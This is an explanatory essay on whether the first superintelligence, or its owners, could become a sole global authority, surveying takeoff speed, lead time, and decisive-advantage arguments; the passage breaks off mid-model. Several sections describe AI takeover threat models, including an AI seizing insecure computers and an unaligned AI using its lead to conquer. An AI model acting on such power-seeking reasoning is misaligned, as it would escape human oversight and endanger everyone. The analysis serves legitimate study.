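# Whether the first superintelligent AI could act as a global coordinator, and the arguments about a race to build it

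## What a first superintelligence and a global coordinator are

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, though several companies have said they mean to build it. Some writers expect the first such system, or the group that controls it, to become a global coordinator, with enough power to settle the world's conflicts and set rules for everyone else. Others expect rivals to catch up, deter the leader or stop the project before it finishes.

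### Superintelligence, takeoff and lead

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early and influential definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. Social skills matter here because a machine that excelled only at physics would be poorly suited to settling disputes between countries. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. If the definition included such groups, many superintelligences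 would already exist, and none has managed to coordinate the world.

Later definitions of superintelligence vary in how capable the system must be. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) apply the term to AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even all of humanity combined. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They write that superintelligence may be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. A system somewhat better than the best diplomats and generals would be a very different candidate for world authority from one that sees us as we see fieldmice, so it helps to ask which kind an argument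 depends on.

Since September 2026, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The executive order behind the change applies the new name to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Recursive self-improvement could make takeoff fast. In this process, AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI, and each generation speeds up work on its successor. Rendall and colleagues note that the loop could also include chip design and manufacture. If progress keeps accelerating this way, the result is an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Rendall and colleagues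 think the early stages are arguably already visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement, production and everyday use.

A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next developer, measured in time. A lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination has a name of its own, decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which the online essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. How much a lead is worth depends on the takeoff. Suppose the front-runner is three months ahead. If takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader has finished before the runner-up begins. If it lasts ten years, the two go through nearly all of it side by side, each improving quickly and neither far in front. The essay makes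 the same argument in general terms and adds that today's large language models, which need long training runs, point to a takeoff of months to years. (It calls this slow; other writers would call the shorter end of that range fast, and the labels cause a good deal of needless disagreement.)

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend. Engineers cannot yet guarantee alignment, and much of the argument about who would end up in charge depends on whether they will be able to.

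### Bostrom's singleton

The idea of one authority over the whole world is much older than AI. Most writers on superintelligence use the version in a short note from 2005, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006). Bostrom took the term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member, and used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It must also be able to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of the planet, because it could not overrule them.

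The definition leaves open what the agency consists of. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify. A superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans.

Bostrom's oddest example of a singleton is a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. While few people accept the code, outsiders lose little by not joining. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another and punish breaches, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads until everyone lives by it. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, even though it has no headquarters and nobody runs it. This stretches the word "agency" considerably, as he more or less admits by saying he means it broadly. An argument for some kind of singleton, which Bostrom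 thought would more likely than not emerge eventually, therefore falls far short of an argument for rule by an AI.

A singleton could hold supreme power but rarely use it. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent singleton might act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as basic security, and stay almost undetectable in daily life. In a comment on *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), Sebastian Hagen described a system of this kind that would let human development continue normally and step in only to block existential catastrophes. If it found a secret project to build a dangerous rival, it could sabotage the hardware without attacking anyone. The definition also covers a much worse case. LessWrong's *Singleton*, the discussion site's wiki entry on the subject, points out that a singleton need not support a civilisation at all and might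 obliterate it on coming to power.

Bostrom thought this loose category was worth naming because all its members share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In these problems, each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but helps bring about a result that is bad for all of them. His leading example is arms races, which he notes are costly even when no war follows. He also worried that a scramble for space would use up its resources, and that evolutionary pressures might lead a population to a terrible outcome. A world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve such problems, because no higher authority can hold those powers to an agreement.

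Bostrom's list also included avoiding extreme inequality. His example was a single state, elite group or individual that gains a decisive technological advantage, "such as superintelligence", and uses it to harm everybody else or to take enormous resources. He conceded that this might also produce a singleton, but thought that one set up in advance could have shared the benefits more fairly. The note that introduced the concept therefore treats the owner of the first superintelligence both as a possible founder of a singleton and as one of the dangers a singleton should prevent.

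Bostrom acknowledged other disadvantages of a singleton. When one state today ruins its economy, others can overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and better-run neighbours offer an example to its reformers. None of these remedies works when there is only one authority, so if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. Better surveillance might also make a bad singleton permanent. Trying to create a singleton by force is itself risky when its opponents have significant power.

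### Command, enforcement and mediation

"Global coordinator" is a popular paraphrase of Bostrom's term "singleton". In *The 6E Essay*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Velikovsky of Newcastle (2023) defines a singleton as "a global coordinator" and adds that humanity needs one. The phrase sounds friendlier than "singleton", and it covers at least three different roles.

A coordinator that commands decides the outcome and imposes it without needing anyone's consent. It needs something close to a decisive strategic advantage, because it has to overcome every major power, including any that combine against it. Amadori and colleagues describe the obvious first use of that advantage, which is to stop all other AI programmes by threat or military engagement.

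A coordinator that enforces agreed rules detects and punishes breaches of terms the parties wrote themselves. The parties can give it this power, so no single developer has to win it in a race. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a treaty that creates a joint international AI project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, with strong punishments for countries that defect. The countries leading the project would then collectively hold a decisive strategic advantage, without any explicit violence. An enforcer able to punish the strongest member could probably also rewrite the rules, so whether it stays an enforcer depends on whether the members can take its power back.

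A mediator supplies information and looks for terms that each side prefers to fighting, but leaves the decision to them. Rendall and colleagues mention that even AGI could monitor arms control agreements, might be less prone than human leaders to the misperceptions that lead to war, and might enable countries to bind themselves to promises. A mediator needs the parties' trust far more than dominance, and it does not have to be the first or only system of its kind. It is also not a singleton, because it has no supremacy to defend. Evidence that AI can help negotiators is therefore weak evidence that the first superintelligence will govern them.

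### Who would hold the power

"The first superintelligence takes charge" can mean that the machine rules or that its owners do. In a 2022 interview quoted by Velikovsky of Newcastle, Bostrom allowed for both, saying the singleton might be "the AI itself, or the country or group that builds it". Rendall and colleagues describe the difference in terms from international relations, where "anarchy" means only that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy. If the AI escaped human control, it "might itself become the hierarch".

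Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion along much the same line. Adherents of what they call the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will develop and how powerful it will become, but they expect humans to lose control of the system and, with it, probably their lives or any say in the future. The two groups differ mainly on whether the operators can keep the system under control.

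Whether a superintelligence would itself rule depends largely, but not entirely, on whether it is aligned. A misaligned system that gained supreme power would hold it for its own purposes. An aligned one would normally leave the power with its owners, but would govern if they intended it to.

It also matters whether the owner is a state or a company, because an AI company operates on the territory of a state, which has an army and police. In the same 2014 reading group, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. A company that built the first superintelligence might keep its lead only until its own government recognized the lead's value.

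### What the claim requires

For the first superintelligence to become a global coordinator by virtue of being first, five things have to be true:

1. One developer gets there ahead of the others by a real margin.
2. The margin lasts long enough to use.
3. The lead turns into power over rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.
4. The power turns into cooperation.
5. All this happens whether or not the system, its makers or anyone else is ready.

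Proponents usually argue for the middle of this chain. In the version of the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues reconstruct, automated AI research makes a small lead insurmountable, and the leader uses it to develop new weapons and defences that let it neutralise its opponents easily. But opponents who can no longer fight back may still not cooperate, and proponents say much less about how the leader would get them to cooperate than about the weapons.

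A lead might also last for reasons that have little to do with self-improving software. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, uses its title term (DEA) to mean a state of competition in which the leader's early gains compound until the follower cannot restore the balance. In its simulations, early leads either fade or compound.

Unlike the other conditions, the one about readiness concerns timing. Without it, the claim is only that the first superintelligence *could* coordinate the world once somebody had decided that it should and had checked that it was safe. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives one reason to expect haste. An actor willing to use a decisive strategic advantage has a strong incentive to take the first one that will work, since waiting gives competitors time to catch up.

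Doubts about the steps add up. Someone who gave each of the five an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the whole chain about 33 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and if one step holds, the others tend to be more likely to hold too. A takeoff of a few weeks would make a clear winner more likely, give rivals less time to respond and widen the technological gap in any confrontation, so people who expect such a fast takeoff can reasonably be confident about several steps at once.

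The world might still get a global coordinator even if the first superintelligence doesn't become one. In a 2022 interview, Bostrom describes a case in which several powers develop advanced AI, none of them dominates, and they later use it to make agreements that bind them all. This would be a multipolar outcome, in which several systems or their controllers hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest, followed by a merger, so the coordinator would not result from anyone having been first.

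Belief in the chain motivates a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that advocates of racing are attracted by the prospect of a lead large enough to give a decisive strategic advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* finds the same idea, often unstated, behind much AI policy work, and quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on the "race to achieve global dominance". The belief has this effect even if it is false or only partly accepted. A government that doesn't want to coordinate anyone will still hurry if it thinks a rival might otherwise end up giving it orders. Rendall and colleagues fear a security dilemma of this sort, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others feel less safe and they respond in kind.

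## The view that the first superintelligence would become the sole top authority

The argument that the first superintelligence would end up in charge of the world developed in stages. I. J. Good argued that machines would become more intelligent than people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky added that one machine could get far ahead of every other project. Bostrom then argued that this machine could take control and probably would.

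### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

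People who quote Good usually stop there, but the documentary filmmaker Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the sentence goes on to require that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opened his own paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he hoped it might solve social problems as well as create them. He thought it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence about whether the mechanism he described would work.

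Good's argument gives no reason to expect the first superintelligent machine to be more powerful than the second. He compared machines only with people, and he didn't say how fast the intelligence explosion would be. Every step of his argument would still hold if a dozen companies in several countries shared thirty years of accelerating progress and none of them gained authority over the others.

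### Yudkowsky on how one project could pull away

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world. The exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson framed the question as the business plan of an imaginary firm, UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better tools, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s but did not come to dominate any industry. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights from a wide community.

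Yudkowsky replied that the difference lay largely in "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's inventions helped his staff but didn't change their brains. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking would improve the system that makes its further improvements.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, used bonds to illustrate how reinvesting gains changes growth. If an investor spends the interest, total returns y grow linearly, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with it, growth depends on what has already accumulated, so dy/dt = my, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky expected that a self-improving AI, with several such loops feeding one another, would either stall because each improvement yielded too little further improvement, or improve at a runaway pace, which he called going "FOOM". A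 gentle takeoff lasting years would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to meet that condition.

The equation alone does not support this. As one commenter on the post pointed out, m can take any value, and no special value divides slow growth from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a slower takeoff while also declining to predict the trajectory in numbers. He answered that human timescales are a very small target, and that one can judge a target's size without knowing the path of whatever might hit it. That would be a good answer if AI development could start at any speed, but it starts at human speed because people do the research and build the parts. Progress therefore stays on human timescales for some time.

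Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then gains 10,000 times the computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if this made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger base. He compared this to piling up uranium until the reaction sustains itself. He expected the real takeoff to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

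Many projects can use the same good design, but Yudkowsky noted in his debate with Hanson that an AI that seizes the world's badly defended computing power may then defend it against other AIs. A head start could therefore let the first AI shut out later ones.

Parts of this argument are dated. A commenter in 2008 suspected that a working AI would consist of a fairly small program and a vast number of learned coefficients, so it would gain little by rewriting the program. That describes today's large language models fairly well. These models also run mostly on specialised chips in data centres, so taking over ordinary home computers would be less useful than it sounds. However, the commenter allowed that an AI might still build a better successor, which is enough for the argument.

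### Takeoff time against lead time

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated the dispute as a question of whether the takeoff would be shorter than the leading project's head start. If the takeoff lasted weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else started, but if it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

To find out what leads are normally like, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

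| Technology | Approximate gap between the two countries |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

All six gaps are far shorter than a takeoff of decades, and nearly all are much longer than one of a few weeks. However, a five-week takeoff would have lasted longer than the gap in human spaceflight. Six cases from one rivalry are a small sample, and measured leads between AI developers are a better guide where they exist. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be closer to AI, because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers had two central ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978, so secrecy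 alone can evidently keep an idea from competitors for several years.

A takeoff of about a year is the hard case. Bostrom imagines one project with a six-month lead over the next. The leader takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence, so it finishes in month 12. The follower starts in month 6 and reaches its crossover in month 15. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader still has three months as a superintelligence before its rival's rapid phase begins. If the lead were only one month, the follower would be two months past its crossover when the leader finished, and the result would be much less clear.

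Bostrom compares rival projects to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap between them widens as the first goes over the top. His growth model describes when this would happen. The rate of improvement, dI/dt, equals the "optimization power" applied to the system (the amount of skilled effort) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). If recalcitrance stays at a constant k and the system does all the work itself, then dI/dt = I/k, which is exponential growth. A project with a fixed lead in time then stays the same multiple ahead of its rival while this growth continues.

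The gap widens if improvement gets easier as the system gets better. In another version of the model, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability, and people outside the system contribute a constant effort c. After the crossover, this gives dI/dt = (c + I)I. If capability doubled every 18 months before the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover, though Bostrom notes that physical limits would intervene first. On this curve, a project one month ahead of its rival is about 8 per cent more capable a month after its own crossover. By month 17 it is twice as capable, and three days before the model predicts infinite capability it is about eleven times as capable. Much of the case for a lone winner therefore rests on faster-than-exponential growth, and Bostrom offers these curves only as illustrations.

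He also considered what might hold a leader back. Rivals copy, spy and hire away staff, and a government may tax, break up or confiscate a successful project. But he doubted that these effects keep growing as the lead widens. A laggard may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to copy it, just as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe.

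### Why an AI might do what the United States did not

A power with a decisive advantage may decline to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival bomb programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

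The United States tried a gentler course in 1946 with the Baruch Plan. It offered to give up its nuclear monopoly and put nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium under an international agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and refused.

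The harsher course might not have worked. In KatjaGrace's reading group on the book, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once and quickly replenishing its few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany, and that losing a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. If the second participant was right, the United States could not have taken over the world, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a country with that ability would behave.

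Bostrom argues that several things that discourage human organisations from seizing power, such as risk aversion, might not discourage an AI. A state will not normally stake all its territory on a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion, although the bet breaks even on average. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last would be indifferent to that bet and would take one at slightly better odds. People also follow moral rules that forbid some acts whatever the payoff, or they stop once they have enough. Bostrom says an AI need not have these limits, but this shows only that an AI without them is possible, and developers may manage to build them in. Caution can also favour seizing power, since a risk-averse AI that expected a hostile rival in six months might consider it more dangerous to wait.

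Uncertainty also deters people from seizing power. Revolutions often disappoint the revolutionaries, and nobody has ever taken over the world, so a human leader can't be sure what would follow. A superintelligence might predict the outcome better, but it would still have to guess what its opponents were hiding, and its new capabilities would be untested in a real conflict.

Conspirators also risk disagreement within their own group. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and disenfranchise the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on. Everyone in the group therefore has a reason to keep the existing rules. An AI that is one unified agent would not face this risk. Hoffman assumes in *Paths to singleton* that agents with the same goals would coordinate well enough to count as one. If that is right, an AI running as thousands of copies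 might not face it either.

These contrasts apply to an AI that pursues its own goals. If the system obeys a government, the government's caution, scruples and factions can still keep it from using its advantage. The AI can give the government better forecasts, but it can't stop generals and ministers from fearing one another.

Unlike the other considerations, the harm a takeover would cause matters to both humans and machines. Conquest by nuclear war would have been appalling even for the winner. Bostrom asks us to imagine a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone and with almost no damage, or one that could persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms. Far more governments would be tempted to take over by such means. This is his best reason for expecting the next monopoly to end differently from the last. It requires technology that can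 do these things, but no theory of AI psychology.

### Bostrom's estimate and Amadori's restatement

Bostrom has always based his prediction of a singleton on more than AI. In the 2022 interview transcribed by Velikovsky of Newcastle, he said a singleton seemed "probably more likely" than a multipolar outcome in the longer term, though "not a certainty". One route he gave was gradual political integration. Ten thousand years ago the largest political units were bands of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers, and since then chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and the European Union have appeared. He saw some retreat from this trend in the previous 10 to 15 years but thought the period too short to mean much. Another route was the later merger of several AI powers. Since his estimate covers all these routes, the chance he would give to a takeover by the first superintelligence, or by its owners, must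 be lower, but he put no number on it.

Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, is much less guarded. He writes in *The Three Filters* (2026) that a large lead in AI would allow an "extremely low-cost, low-risk takeover" of every other country, followed by permanent and total control. Whoever built the system would feel pressure to establish a singleton immediately, before anyone else finished a rival. He doubts that several AI powers could stay in balance, because advantages in AI compound. The balance would hold if AI's usefulness in war reached the limits of physics before any lead became decisive, but he considers this unlikely. It might also hold if the AIs could enforce an agreement among themselves, but he thinks AIs capable of this would arrive only after the danger had passed or the damage had been done.

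Amadori means this as a warning and wants an international agreement to stop or slow the development of superintelligence. He expects governments to seize any promising private project, and he fears that a controllable superintelligence would produce a dictatorship able to monitor everyone's thoughts, which he calls a "nightmare singleton". He refers readers to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* for why superintelligence would be so powerful, and he writes more about the consequences of an overwhelming advantage than about whether one would exist. He also predicts that the superpowers would probably go to war before either had finished. If so, the belief that the first to build superintelligence takes everything may prevent anyone from building it.

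### From most capable to sole authority

Some AI system will always be the most capable, just as some country always has the largest economy. To become the sole authority, a system would need a lead large enough to overrule everyone else combined. In KatjaGrace's reading group, Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold increase in productivity, and would have only a modest fraction of world output after a ten-thousandfold increase. Another participant objected that a project needn't match the whole economy if it could overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the main armies, or steal what others produce. Christiano agreed that very rapid change would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat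 AI as exceptional.

The view therefore depends heavily on speed and surprise. In a slow takeoff, as *Astral Codex Ten* describes it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, political and economic competition among many parties would do more to decide the outcome than any single agent. Surprise is also hard to count on once governments have read the argument. Bostrom himself expected states to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff, and expected powerful states to steal or destroy projects abroad.

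The leader must also keep its progress to itself. Hoffman points out that the most profitable use of an advanced AI may be to rent it out, which would let wealthy rivals use it to build their own. Leaks also help rivals catch up, because copying something known to work is easier than discovering it. The leader can pull away from its rivals only if keeping the AI to itself is more profitable than renting it out, or if it is willing to give up the income.

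Even then, the AI would have to be able to take control without using up or destroying too much. Hoffman argues that strong countries and companies today don't simply take everything from weaker ones because conquest uses a lot of resources and destroys much of what makes the victim worth conquering, above all the willing work of its people. An AI could avoid part of this problem by running copies of itself on captured hardware, but its victims might band together to punish theft or rig their machines to become useless if captured. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats even the possibility that an AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage as a premise that needs its own defence. Bostrom's comparison of takeoff times and leads doesn't provide that defence, because it shows how a project could end up with no rival at its level but not what it could then do to a country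 with nuclear-armed submarines.

Finally, the authority has to last. Hoffman assumes that a singleton would always be stable, since it would have the motive and the means to suppress rivals. Bostrom claimed only that it might be stable, and noted that cryptography could make a centralised singleton harder to form.

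## The view that a lead can become permanent without a sudden jump

Bostrom's comparison of takeoff times and leads suggests that a slow takeoff would involve several competitors, none far in front. Some later writers accept the slow takeoff but argue that a modest lead could still grow into lasting dominance, because the leader keeps its discoveries secret, larger economies may start to grow faster than smaller ones, or the leader's profits pay for hardware that rivals can't afford.

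### Kokotajlo on hoarded innovations

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Kokotajlo assumed that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a prediction he had heard from Paul Christiano. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives some support for the lower figure. It reports that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year while human research effort grew by less than 5 per cent, and predicts a century of technological progress in under ten years once AI can replace human researchers. Kokotajlo thought that even in this gradual future there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

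Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and technology now moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (about four months) should be enough. But the 30-year figure comes from great powers that already owned much of the world's industry, so a company would presumably need a longer lead. The German army of 1939, which Kokotajlo imagines sending back to 1910, might also have run short of fuel and spare parts.

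Critics had told him that no project could get this far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose that each year the leader makes 10 secret discoveries, the runner-up makes 9 secret ones, and the rest of the world publishes 80. After five years the leader can use 450 discoveries and the runner-up 445. The leader has made only about a tenth of the world's discoveries, but it is ahead of everybody and its lead grows every year. If discoveries also speed up research, the lead grows even faster.

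A lead can become permanent this way only if secrets leak slowly. Kokotajlo expected that they would, because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become 10 to 100 times faster at passing on or stealing secrets. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but a whole economy has far more ways to leak secrets than one company. A project can also reveal its methods by selling products, and Kokotajlo thought investors or a parent company could support a leading project for about five years without that income. It is doubtful that this would be enough to keep the lead if the economy is booming, since rivals that sell products would have rapidly growing sums to reinvest. A government could keep up more easily by taxing the growing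 economy.

In his scenario, the lead falls to six months during the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years. Six months would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo didn't expect a human group to use such an advantage for conquest, but he worried that an unaligned AI in the leading project might. He thought a project with an aligned AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

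### The flaw he found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that within a few months he had noticed an important flaw in one of his key arguments. The problem is that a lead automatically gets shorter when everyone speeds up. Suppose the leader is one year ahead, and then progress becomes ten times faster everywhere at once. The follower now needs only about five weeks to make the discoveries that separate them. To be three years ahead in the faster world, the leader would need discoveries that would once have taken thirty years to make. Kokotajlo came to think that the more widely distributed a takeoff is, the less likely anyone is to gain a decisive advantage from it.

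The claim in his original title can still be true, because other projects may not share the acceleration. If the leading project works at ten times the old speed for a year while everyone else continues as before, its lead grows by nine years of progress at the old speed. A company might do this by automating its own research and keeping the method secret. The argument then depends on how much of the speed-up stays inside one project, which moves it partly back towards Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI pulling away.

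### Davidson on outgrowing the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson suggests that a country might gain the same decisive strategic advantage if it came to produce nearly all of the world's output, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm.

As with Bostrom's rival projects, exponential growth at a shared rate keeps the ratio between two economies fixed, so one that starts twice as big stays twice as big. Davidson expects growth to change after AGI, because a country could then turn output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and use that labour to produce more output. The growth rate itself would rise as the economy got bigger. (He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.)

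In the simplest version, growth is proportional to the square of output, so dY/dt = kY². The solution is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output. If k is 0.05 a year, two economies of size 2 and 1 at first grow at 10 and 5 per cent a year. After eight years the larger has reached 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 6. A year later it is 11. The larger economy's output would become infinite at year 10, so the equation, like Bostrom's steepest curve, must fail before then.

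Smaller economies can outgrow a larger one by trading with each other. If three economies of size 1 trade so freely that they grow as one, their combined output starts at 3 against the leader's 2 and reaches 30 against its 5 after six years. To pull ahead, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A share of a quarter cannot grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives roughly his figure. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

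Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to reproduce the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips. Davidson considers a case where a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's remaining output, and if economies were doubling every year or even every week, it would soon recover. It could also threaten a break to negotiate terms that kept it growing faster than its trading partners.

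Copying is the objection Davidson takes most seriously. Followers can learn from a product by taking it apart, and the leader's companies would also want to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by, for example, telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid many profitable sales, and Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so. He thinks the most likely solution is for the United States and its allies to act together to extend existing export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also be able to stop the technology from spreading.

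In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter who refers to the 2019 post as his own thought Davidson was overrating copying. The commenter argued that if China were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still take the usual time to understand a Chinese product, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson answered that copying is just designing with extra clues, so AI should speed it up as much as it speeds up invention. They disagreed partly because the commenter was assuming that only one side had superintelligence, while Davidson was assuming that both sides had good AI. Davidson then estimated that, in a very fast software takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each smarter and thinking four times faster. He agreed that a follower might then copy too slowly to keep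 up.

They still disagreed about how quickly factories and robots can multiply. Davidson expects the burst of software progress to level off, leaving followers with nearly equal AI and perhaps years of industrial growth in which to catch up. His opponent expected the leader to own more than half of the world's useful machinery by then. Neither has direct evidence about how fast a robot economy can double.

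Even a country whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's would eventually hit the limits of technology, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leading country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Most of the sun's energy can be captured only there, since about a billionth of it reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 60 per cent of the resources in space.

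A bloc that had outgrown the rest of the world would face the same problem as Bostrom's conspirators, since each winning majority can split again and exclude some of its members. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own economy from splitting.

He also considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could do it alone. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital that everyone else owns. Starting from $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. It would have to do all this before its competitors caught up or its government intervened.

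### RAND's model

RAND's report on decisive economic advantage, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, replaces Davidson's single measure of output with several linked gaps between a leading bloc and a follower. The technology gap Δx measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap Δz measures how much more AI labour the leader uses in its economy, and the hardware gap Δh measures how much more capacity it has to run AI. The capital gap Δκ covers ordinary capital such as factories and equipment. The gaps are logarithmic, so zero means equality and 4.6 means a hundredfold difference.

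The income gap Δy combines them:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. When hardware is scarce, Δh takes the place of Δz, because AI that a country can't run produces nothing. Three equations give the yearly change in the other gaps:

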